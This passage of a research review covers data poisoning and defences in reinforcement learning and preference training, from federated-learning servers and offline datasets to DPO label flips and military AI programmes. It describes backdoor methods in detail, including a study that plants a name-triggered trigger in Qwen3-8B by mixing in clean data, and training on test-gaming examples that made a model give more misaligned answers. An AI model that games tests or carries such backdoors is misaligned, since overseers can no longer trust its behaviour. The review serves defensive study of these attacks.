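Li and colleagues proved that pre-training reaches an approximate equilibrium. For any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, this takes on the order of 1/ε² updates of the server's policy, each using on the order of 1/ε⁴ sampled runs. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 100 times as many updates and a million times as many runs in total, not counting the extra steps the attackers need.

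The algorithm finds only a local equilibrium. Small changes to either side's policy bring almost no improvement, but a very different policy might still do much better.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The two sides' rewards must be exactly opposed, so that

server's reward = c × (attacker's reward) + d

for some negative c. This is natural if the attacker only wants to raise the model's loss. Pan and colleagues say it also holds for backdoors, but with the reward defined above, a backdoor attacker can gain while the server's reward stays the same.

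Rewards must also change smoothly as the policies change, and an attacker who can find no small improvement must already have the best possible attack (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). Li and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not justify this condition here and cite experimental support instead. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that calculates how each adjustment depends on the starting policy. The experiments used Reptile, a faster shortcut that omits this calculation.

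A separate result concerns attacks missing from pre-training. It bounds the difference between the server's performance against a new attack and its average performance against m known ones by

(2ηG²/m) Σ‖d′ − dᵢ‖ + [(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)] ‖d′ − d̄‖

Here d′ describes how training unfolds under the new attack, dᵢ describes it under known attack i, and d̄ is the average of the dᵢ. Each distance runs from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1. G is the upper limit on how steeply rewards change with the policy, H is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor.

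The bound is reassuring only if the new attack closely resembles the known ones. With γ = 0.99 and 200 rounds, the factor in square brackets is about 87, which is also the largest possible total reward if each round is worth at most 1. Suppose that in each round the new attack has a 1 per cent chance of producing an update that no known attacker would send. The distance over the whole run is then about 0.87, so the bound allows the total reward to drop by at least 75 out of 87. The bound also assumes that the new attack is fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns to exploit the server's adjustments.

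### Results on digits and photographs

Li and colleagues tested the defence on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object). In each round, the server used 10 of the 100 clients. Five clients were hostile in most backdoor attacks, and 20 were hostile in the attack that split its trigger into pieces. For attacks that only degrade the model, the main text gives 10 hostile clients, but the appendix gives 20.

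The defence has two versions. The simpler one was trained only against attackers with fixed methods, while the full Stackelberg version was trained against attackers that learn. The table gives the simpler version's results on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the average accuracy on ordinary images, then the backdoor's average success rate, both in per cent. A success rate of about 10 per cent is normal for a model without a backdoor.

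| Attack | Trimmed average | Norm limit and median | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Learning server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 11 | 53 / 12 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| Reversed updates (IPM) | 65 / 12 | 52 / 12 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 6 |
| Updates tailored to degrade the model (LMP) | 62 / 10 | 51 / 12 | 71 / 10 | 71 / 4 |
| Backdoor | 70 / 100 | 52 / 53 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 1 |
| Backdoor with split trigger | 69 / 77 | 49 / 63 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
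| IPM and backdoor | 64 / 100 | 51 / 58 | 68 / 3 | 69 / 0 |
| LMP and split trigger | 64 / 73 | 48 / 63 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

(FLTrust is a filter that compares each update with one the server computes from its own trusted data. Its results for no attack and for the plain backdoor are identical to four decimal places, which may be a copying error.)

The learning server has the clearest advantage when the trigger is split. When nobody attacks, it loses almost no accuracy, while the combination of a norm limit and a median loses about 18 percentage points. But the simpler version was trained against all four basic attacks in the table, so these figures don't show how it would handle a new one. Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that every defence faced the same conditions, and they give no margins of error.

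Against attackers that learn, the simpler version recovered slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. The full version adapted quickly on both. It also did well against LMP, which was missing from its pre-training, and performed only slightly worse than a version pre-trained against it.

On MNIST, the full version reduced a learning attacker's average backdoor success to 21 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for CRFL, an existing defence that limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. The full version was also tested against two backdoor methods missing from its pre-training, which succeeded 1 and 23 per cent of the time. The second of these used a split trigger, and it succeeded 22 per cent of the time against CRFL. Pre-training had included pieces of that trigger, so the attack was partly familiar.

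Li and colleagues tested the server against two more attacks that it had not been trained on, both adaptive. Its average accuracy on MNIST was 86.9 and 87.2 per cent, slightly higher than the 86.5 per cent against the learning attacker used in training. Without an attack or a defence, accuracy was 90.2 per cent. One of the new attackers was a restricted version of the training attacker, with one number to adjust instead of three, so the server's success against it is unsurprising. The other needed access to the honest clients' updates in every round.

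The defence was weaker when the server didn't know the backdoor's details. With an unfamiliar trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. If the server knew the trigger but not which wrong label the attacker wanted, its protection was unstable because it sometimes defended against a different label.

For the main backdoor tests, Li and colleagues trained the learning attackers against the server's starting policy before the real run began. This is a more demanding test than reusing attacks designed for other defences, but they don't describe retraining those attackers against the policy the server reached after adjusting.

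### Where the reward comes from

The server can't calculate its true reward during the real run because the clients keep their data private. It estimates the reward from a small sample of real images, images that a generative model produces from that sample, and images that the server reconstructs from the clients' updates.

The server's sample of real data has to be representative. With 100 real images of digits, average accuracy under the reversed-update attack was 89.5 per cent. With 60 images it was 85.5 per cent, and with 20, which by chance left out two of the ten digits, it was 69.0 per cent. A larger but unbalanced sample that left out one digit gave 75.7 per cent. An intrusion detector would probably have the same problem with new malware, since a server with no examples of it could not test whether the shared model recognised it.

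A trusted sample gives the server something the attacker can't falsify, which the online defence by Nika and colleagues also required. The reconstructed images are less secure because hostile clients send updates too, and might be able to craft ones that produce misleading images and so poison the defending agent's reward. Li and colleagues did not test this. According to one passage in their appendix, the server even reconstructs its initial sample from the first 20 rounds of updates, instead of starting with trusted images.

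Reconstruction also undermines the main reason for using federated learning, which is to keep the clients' data private. The server distorts the images before using them, but by then it has already recovered them.

### How realistic the simulated attackers are

Neither pre-training in simulation nor adjustment during the real run worked alone. Under the reversed-update attack on CIFAR-10, a server that used its pre-trained policy without adjusting it averaged 12.8 per cent accuracy, little better than guessing among ten classes. A server that adjusted from a random starting policy averaged 37.6 per cent. Pre-training therefore helped the server learn quickly, but the simulation differed too much from the real run to produce a policy that worked without adjustment.

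The simulated attackers are probably stronger than real ones in some ways, because they know the defence fully and can practise against it at length. *POLAR* (2025), which presents a newer backdoor attack that uses reinforcement learning, notes that earlier attacks of this kind often needed too much computing to be practical. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes an attack by coordinated clients that defeated trimmed averaging and three other filters, but acknowledges that the attacker must control several clients and know which filter the server uses.

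All the hostile clients under one simulated attacker must take the same action, so they can't divide the work. Each attacker also bases its choice only on the current model, not on what happened earlier. A real attacker could behave honestly for the first 50 or 100 rounds, while the server is still updating its policy, and then attack. The server could still change its filter settings as the model changed, but its policy would be adjusted to a period without attacks. Nobody seems to have tested this.

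Pan and colleagues wrote that a universal defence would need a very large set of practice attacks, which would make pre-training slow, and that learning from such a varied set would also be difficult. Their simulated experiments therefore covered only some of the things a server might not know.

### Servers that keep a record of each client

No one seems to have independently replicated the meta-Stackelberg results. Several later defences also let the server learn, but focus more on individual clients. Wang et al. (2025), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-Based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, estimate what kind of data each client is training on and compare it with that client's past and with the shared model. A learned policy then sets the weight of each update. They report that this protects against sophisticated attacks much better than widely used defences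 do. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) treats each client's trustworthiness as a hidden state that the server must infer over many rounds.

Keeping a record makes it harder for a client to attack repeatedly without consequences, but it also lets an attacker build trust and then exploit it. In *Learning to evade* (2026), hostile clients learn when to behave honestly and when to attack, without seeing the server's trust scores. With 20 per cent of clients hostile, they reduced accuracy on MNIST to 26.6 per cent under MAB-RFL, a reputation-based defence, compared with 92.7 per cent under a fixed attack and 89.8 per cent under an earlier adaptive attack. A defence could therefore pass tests against both of those attacks and still fail against clients that learn when to attack.

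*EnCAgg* (2026) filters updates by grouping similar ones together, and tests this filter against an attacker who knows how it works and can see some or all of the honest updates. The attacker simulates the server's filtering and adjusts each false update to make it more likely to pass. In a similar test of the meta-Stackelberg server, the attacker would have to simulate the server's learning as well as its filters, because the attacker's behaviour in early rounds affects which settings the server chooses later.

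## Learning from stored recordings and human preferences

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records and doesn't act until training is over. Developers use this method where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and driving. The same would be true of a live military network.

*CS-GBA* (2026) points out that an offline agent can't correct a false belief through experience, so it can't discover a falsified reward by trying the action again.

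### Actions that nobody recorded

An offline agent can judge a policy only if the records contain similar situations and actions. Researchers call this coverage, and measure it with the concentrability coefficient:

C = max d(s, a)/μ(s, a)

d(s, a) is the share of the time that the policy would take action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the records. If a policy would restore machines from backup 5 per cent of the time, but only 0.5 per cent of the records show this, the ratio d/μ is 10. The coefficient C is the largest such ratio. If the agent's average error on the recorded data is ε and no reward exceeds R, the error in its action values under the new policy is at most 2RCε/(1 − γ), so poor coverage, which makes C large, can magnify small errors.

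*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to sequences. If each action in a five-step sequence is twice as likely under the policy as in the records, the whole sequence is 32 times as likely. The paper's upper bound on error likewise grows as C to the power of the number of steps, though the actual loss may be smaller.

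Many offline algorithms avoid actions that are poorly covered in the training data. According to *CS-GBA*, this can also filter out crude poisoning, because badly falsified records look unlike the rest of the data. Zhou and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need conspicuous records.

### Making rare behaviour disappear

The attacker contributes to a shared dataset and slightly alters rare sequences so that they resemble common ones. The agent then has fewer examples of unusual but important behaviour, such as turning a corner when most of the driving is straight.

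Zhou and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on four learning algorithms, using three simulated robots and a driving simulator. The attacker altered 1 per cent of the data, changing each number by at most 5 per cent of the largest value in the recorded state or action. Average reward fell by 83 per cent, or by 90 per cent if the attacker could use the internal features of an agent it had trained. Reward fell least in driving, by 68 per cent in the simpler version of the attack. An attacker who could reach only 1 per cent of the data still reduced one robot's reward by 70 per cent.

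Even behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions without estimating values, lost between 67 and 89 per cent. This is surprising when 99 per cent of the data is unaltered. The main results have no margins of error, and losses this large need independent replication.

Zhou and colleagues tested only one defence, an anomaly detector called GradCon. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, it found about a quarter of the poisoned entries, and more than 90 per cent of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, was 12.5 per cent, compared with over 87 per cent on other datasets.

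A stricter filter might make matters worse, because discarding unusual records could do some of the same damage as the attack. Zhou and colleagues also tested a less effective form of the attack that deletes the rare sequences instead of altering them. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calls for defences that go beyond detecting outliers, such as more robust estimates of value.

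Zhou and colleagues suggest generating extra data for poorly covered situations, checking whether recorded sequences are plausible, and penalising uncertainty about whole sequences, but they tested none of these. Generated data would help only if the generator had learned about those situations from records that the attacker hadn't altered.

*BAFFLE* (2022) showed how attackers can also hide backdoors in offline datasets. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack, which needs no trigger after training, did as much damage at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent as *BAFFLE* did at 10 per cent. *CS-GBA* makes backdoors more efficient by concentrating on the records that most influence learning. The voting certificates described earlier suit offline learning because the agent collects no new data.

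### A corrupted model of the environment

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment may update the model from recent recordings. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* attacks this update. The agent starts with a model trained on a million clean steps and updates it with 5,000 new ones. The attacker can alter 10 per cent of the new steps, changing only the recorded next state. In the main tests, the attacker has white-box access to the model and can practise in a clean copy of the environment.

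The agent's score fell by 4 to 25 per cent across 12 simulated control tasks. In two of the tasks, a version of the attack with a random target did more damage than the carefully planned one.

The attacker kept its changes about as large as the errors the clean model already made, so they were hard to detect. The researchers tested a detector that adds up unusually large prediction errors along each recorded run and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it caught 40 per cent of the poisoned runs when the attacker made little effort to hide, and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of clean runs. It caught only 8 per cent under the stealthier attack used in the main tests, hardly better than chance.

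They also tested TRIM, a training method that repeatedly discards the records with the largest prediction errors, in this case a fifth of them. In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to walk, the unpoisoned agent scored 866. A poisoned agent scored 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. (The attacker hid less carefully here than in the 12-task comparison, where the humanoid scored 775.)

The researchers suspect that the attack makes TRIM discard honest records. But even if all the discarded records were honest, the poisoned share would rise only from 10 to 12.5 per cent. In a separate test without TRIM, the agent still scored 317 with 20 per cent of the records poisoned, so the larger share of poison can't explain a score of 183 on its own. TRIM may have removed the honest records that the old model predicted worst and could learn most from. Chance may have contributed too, since scores varied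 by more than 300 points between test episodes and the study doesn't report repeated training runs for this comparison.

If the records are stored in order, a simpler check is whether the next state in each record matches the starting state in the following one, as it should. An attacker can pass this check by altering both copies, but that limits which changes will work. With 5 per cent of the steps altered in this way, the humanoid scored 784, compared with 868 without poisoning.

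The attack doesn't always require full knowledge of the model. In a preliminary test, an attacker prepared the poison using a surrogate model trained on one task, while the victim used a different model that covered many tasks. The victim's average scores on two tasks fell by 18 and 19 per cent, although scores varied widely between episodes.

### Comparisons as training data

Developers often train language models on human judgements instead of numerical rewards. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

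e^r(A)/(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback traditionally estimates these rewards first and then trains the language model to earn them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward estimates and trains the model on the comparisons themselves. The model's policy π gives the probability of each answer to a prompt. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, DPO minimises −log σ(z), where

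z = β [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π₀ is a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this training; β sets how strongly the new policy is kept close to π₀; and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.2, and β is 1. The loss is 0.69. If training raises A to 0.3 and lowers B to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.29. If an attacker had swapped the labels, the same change would have raised the loss to 1.39, so training would push the model towards B instead.

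Unlike random labelling mistakes, an attacker's flipped preference labels can all push the learner in the same direction. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker can rewrite a fixed share of the comparisons. It also requires coverage, meaning that the data must contain at least some examples of good behaviour.

### Discarding the most influential comparisons

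Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that doesn't try to identify the flipped labels. They study log-linear policies, in which fixed numerical features of an answer, multiplied by learned weights, determine its probability. In such a policy, flipping a label always changes that comparison's pull on the weights by the same amount,

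s = β × (distance between the two answers' features)

The defender can calculate s before training, and its value doesn't depend on which answer is labeled as preferred. If β is 1 and two answers have features (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), s is 0.89. If the second answer's features were (0.6, 0.8) instead, s would be 0.28, so flipping the label would have about a third of the effect.

The defender assumes that the attacker has flipped at most K labels. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest s and minimises the average DPO loss on the rest. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives those with the highest s very little weight. Either version can add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², to keep the parameters θ close to their reference values θ₀.

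Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far Trim-K's training gradient, the direction and size of the pull on the weights, can differ from that of ordinary DPO on clean data. With N comparisons, the difference is at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

S is the sum of the removed scores and δ is the highest remaining score. The first term covers the loss of honest comparisons and the second covers flips that survive the trimming. The bound holds for every fixed set of up to K flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows about the defence.

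But the theorem doesn't prove that trimming helps. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 100, the removed scores average 1.5 and δ is 1.2. The bound is then 0.40. Without any defence, the worst 100 flips could change the gradient by at most S/N, or 0.15. The published formula always gives a larger number than this limit, because it adds other positive terms to S/N. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter bound that uses the actual effect of removing the honest comparisons, which may be much smaller. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

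Dividing the gradient bound by μ, a measure of how sharply the loss curves, extends the guarantee to the trained model. This requires the weights to stay within a limited region during training. The guarantee is weak when μ is small. The penalty strengthens it by replacing μ with μ + λ, but also limits the model's performance when there is no attack.

### How the defence performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers, with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are. They measured how far each policy's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a policy trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference.

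| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Random-noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
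| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The targeted attack comes from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by the same researchers. It chooses flips that together steer the model towards a particular policy, and many of these have modest scores. Trimming removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs. It also removed nearly 28,000 honest comparisons, so the flipped share fell from 30 to about 25 per cent, and the result was worse than with no defence.

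Trimming helped only when combined with the penalty, and most of the improvement came from the penalty. WDPO, an existing method designed to handle changes in the population whose preferences the data reflect, did even better against the targeted attack. Its distance stays at about 0.1 whatever the attacker does, even when there is no attack. The random-noise correction was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, so testing with random errors can be a poor guide to security.

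The defender in that test knew that K was zero, which is the only reason trimming appears to do no harm when there is no attack. A defender who still prepared for 48,000 flips had a distance of 0.018, or 0.007 with soft trimming.

The defence can also do more harm than a small attack. In tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the attacker flipped between 5 and 30 per cent of the labels. At 5 per cent, trimming with the penalty left the policy at least twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. At 20 and 30 per cent, trimming with the penalty left the policy closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did on all three datasets.

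No experiment optimised the flips against the trimming rule. An attacker who knew K could choose pairs just below the cut-off, so that trimming removed only honest ones. Most experiments trained a set of weights on fixed numerical summaries of text, a few used a small neural network, and none trained a full language model. They measured how close the resulting policy was to one trained on clean data, not the quality of its answers.

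### Diluting the poison

Mixing suspect data with plenty of clean data is a common defence, and it partly worked against the attack on the learned model of the environment. With 500 poisoned steps, expanding the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000 steps raised the humanoid's score from 521 to 679, recovering a little under half of the loss. The number of poisoned steps seemed to matter as well as their share, since the score was higher, at 739, with 250 poisoned steps out of 5,000 (5 per cent) than with 500 out of 25,000 (2 per cent).

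Dilution can also backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had little effect on their own but created a backdoor when mixed with clean ones. In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers from prompts that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these examples never answered ordinary questions in German.

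They added 100,000 lists that the model had produced without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. The trained copy then answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 98.7 per cent when lists made without the instruction were added.

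The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with the task of continuing a list. The model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, so the model links German to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

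L = 1/(1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the model's initial resistance to linking German with the task and with the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 0.03.

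The experimental results are broadly consistent. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the German responses, but replacing half only reduced the effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings they tested.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. Replacing 80 per cent of the examples with clean ones raised the figure to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction, it was only 4.5 per cent.

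A small classifier of handwritten digits showed the same pattern. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label 7. After training on 500 of these, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 per cent.

Dilution doesn't always strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent of preference data failed to create a universal backdoor. In other work on language-model pre-training, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean text. In the German experiment, the backdoor weakened again when there were so many clean examples that a typical training batch contained no poisoned ones.

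The study covers two small language models and one image classifier. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. None involved pre-training, larger models, preference labels or offline reinforcement learning. The attack on the humanoid had no trigger, which may be why dilution weakened it.

Records of the same task from a trusted source may be the most dangerous clean data for a defender to use, though they are the most natural choice. If the suspect records all carry a unit's name or a particular sensor's format, that marker could become the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such markers before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this. A defender who examines a suspect batch on its own could also find nothing wrong, so the defender has to test a model trained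 on the final mixture, using prompts or states that contain each source's markers.

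## What is known of these defences in military use

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an enemy poisoning a military reinforcement learning system, and no public account of an armed force relying on such a system to defend a live network, radio link or radar. Armed forces rarely disclose their defences or the attacks that got past them, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that neither has happened. They mostly disclose research programmes, a few field trials, and AI systems that do other jobs.

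The closest thing to an official statement comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon. *SABER*, its web page about a programme that tests battlefield AI, lists data poisoning among the attacks that researchers have confirmed in theory but nobody has practically demonstrated "in operational settings". DARPA concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

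There are a few suspected cases of poisoning in civilian life. Abraham and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attacks on learning systems had already occurred in the wild, but their main example of poisoning, the mislabelled files on VirusTotal, is based on what people believed an antivirus company had done. A newer case involves Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts. The trade news site ExecutiveGov cites a study that describes the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and follow-up research that found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a site without having trained on it, so the citations don't prove that anyone poisoned a model.

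### Systems in service

The military AI systems that get the most public attention help people analyse information. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military uses one, the Maven Smart System, for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting sophisticated systems of this type. Unlike these systems, the network defender in the Australian studies acted by itself and learned from the results.

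The article argues that enemies will attack the data behind such systems, as well as bases and ships. Decision-support systems generally work better with more sources, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own sensor data with commercial and public information, which an enemy can falsify more easily.

Forged images in such a system count as poisoning only if developers also train a new version on them. Deleting the images from the archive afterwards doesn't remove what that version has learned from them.

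### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA's first large programme on the subject was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* explains that existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that researchers often judged them by simplistic measures with little relevance to security. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack and a more realistic way to test those defences.

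GARD's public results are mostly tools. Armory is a virtual platform that lets researchers repeat the same attack against different defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences, and DARPA (2021) lists poisoning among the threats the library covers. APRICOT is a collection of images for testing whether printed patches can fool an object detector in the real world. Google also contributed examples of common defences for researchers to study.

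In March 2024 a DARPA official, Matt Turek, announced that the Pentagon's central AI office had received some of GARD's tools. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek describes GARD's defences as state of the art. His examples were both evasion attacks, one using noise added to sensor data and the other a sticker that could make a system mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. DARPA does not seem to have published any measurement of how much these tools improve a fielded system's resistance to attack.

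DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is assembling a red team, which plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the pipeline that carries data to developers. The pipeline may matter most for poisoning, because false data can enter it long before anyone trains a model.

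Bastian's plan covered about two years:

1. Four months to settle the plan and the experiments.
2. Nine months of work on ground vehicles, with four exercises. The first results serve as baselines for both attackers and defenders, and the red team improves its methods between tests.
3. A repeat of the exercises with drones.
4. A final stage to write up the lessons and tactics.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the ground vehicle carries colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, since fooling one may not be enough. The team also receives different amounts of information about its target in different tests. These tests should show how much secrecy protects a real system, which the surrogate-model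 experiments could measure only in simulation.

SABER appears to have no published results yet. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems to develop attack techniques and tools for the programme. The published plans contain little about training. A red team that attacks a finished vehicle during an exercise could miss poison that takes effect only after developers retrain on the recordings.

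### Robots in the field

The US, Britain and Australia held a trial called TORVICE in South Australia in late 2023. Robotic ground vehicles stood in for mobile launchers and other machines on long-range firing missions, and Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on them. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called the testing rigorous, but it gives no figures for how well the vehicles performed under these attacks.

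Sending a vehicle false position signals during a mission tests its operation but not its training. However, developers commonly reuse field recordings to train software, so a trial like TORVICE could be extended into a poisoning test with little extra work. Testers would retrain one copy of the software on the recordings made under attack and another on clean ones, then compare the two.

DARPA ran another exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in mid-October 2026, with vehicles from RACER, the off-road driving programme that also supplies SABER's ground vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes one vehicle scouting ahead of three others and the group firing a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a person had to approve any use of weapons. The exercise tested teamwork against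 simulated threats, and nobody reported an attempt to corrupt the vehicles' data.

### Training for more than one game

None of these trials involved a learning network defender, so the case for or against using one still rests on simulation. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the US National Security Agency argued in *Network Defense is Not a Game* that mastering one fixed simulation may mean little on a real network. Networks lack the fixed rules of a board game. Machines and connections change, users take up new habits, intruders switch methods, and organisations disagree about which services matter most.

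Their remedy is to train and test on a wide range of networks. The designer writes a program that makes random choices each time it runs. One run might produce 12 machines and an intruder who scans quietly, and the next might produce 40 machines and an intruder who scans aggressively. The designer can set the odds of each choice using real logs. Since the program sets out the range of conditions, the designer can state where the defender works and where it is untested.

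The supporting experiment used the ten-node network described earlier. The defender saw counts of events at each host, such as file transfers, web requests, failed logins and scans. An episode ended when the intruder stole real or decoy data, or after 100 steps. Three learning algorithms were trained at various learning rates. A training run of five million steps contained about 120,000 episodes.

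The outcome depended heavily on the settings, even against an intruder with known methods. One version of deep Q-learning approached the maximum average reward of 1 by luring the intruder into a decoy network. With PPO at a learning rate of 0.01, the intruder escaped with the real data most of the time. Against the intruder who imitated ordinary users, the successful algorithm failed to learn a suitable policy, and the intruder usually stole the real data.

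A clearer test of poisoning would have the intruder change its behaviour after training. The researchers also did not move a defender from the simulator to a real network, so the experiment illustrates their broader claim about real networks but does not test it directly. The CAGE defender's failure when the intruder changed its route also supports that claim.

The paper also disputes how realistic much poisoning research is. Many studies let the attacker rewrite observations or rewards directly, which on a network would mean tampering with traffic and logs. The researchers say ordinary measures such as encryption can prevent this. They consider it more realistic for an attacker to influence observations indirectly, through its own behaviour, or to interfere with the defender's actions.

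If they are right, the Australian experiments with falsified reports overstate the danger, but probably only in part. Encryption protects a log on its way to the defender, but it can't help if the intruder already controls the machine that writes the log. In the 2018 study, the attacker did control the infected machines it made look clean. Raising a false alarm on an uninfected machine would be harder, though the intruder could still provoke a technically accurate alarm by sending that machine suspicious traffic.

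### Ordinary protections and what gets past them

Much of the practical advice on poisoning concerns how data is handled rather than learning algorithms. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its US and foreign partners issued guidance on securing the data used by AI systems. It treats data as part of the supply chain, with effects on every phase of a system's life. To counter poisoning, ExecutiveGov's summary highlights verifying where data came from when it is collected and running quality controls.

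Provenance checks record the source of each item and confirm that nobody has altered it since, for instance with a digital signature. They stop an outsider from adding forged records or editing stored ones, but they don't prevent an enemy from staging what the sensors record. ExecutiveGov relays an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles appear in the images used to train a target-recognition system. If the enemy does this by repainting the vehicles, the photographs are authentic and would pass the checks.

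Quality controls check for impossible values, duplicates and records that contradict one another, and they catch carelessly poisoned data. The attacks on stored recordings described in the previous section got past more sophisticated detectors than most organisations use, because the attacker kept each change small.

Access control limits who can write to the training data, change the reward or replace the model. It is the most direct defence against the attacker who subtracted from a radio controller's rewards. It does not stop a jammer, which needs no access to the system to control when a radio's packets fail.

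In offline retraining, the system in use stays fixed while developers collect data, inspect it and train a copy. Attackers lose the rapid feedback that dynamic poisoning depends on, because they have to wait for the next version to see what their last batch of false data achieved. But a team that retrains weekly leaves its defender up to a week behind a new kind of intrusion, plus the time inspection takes.

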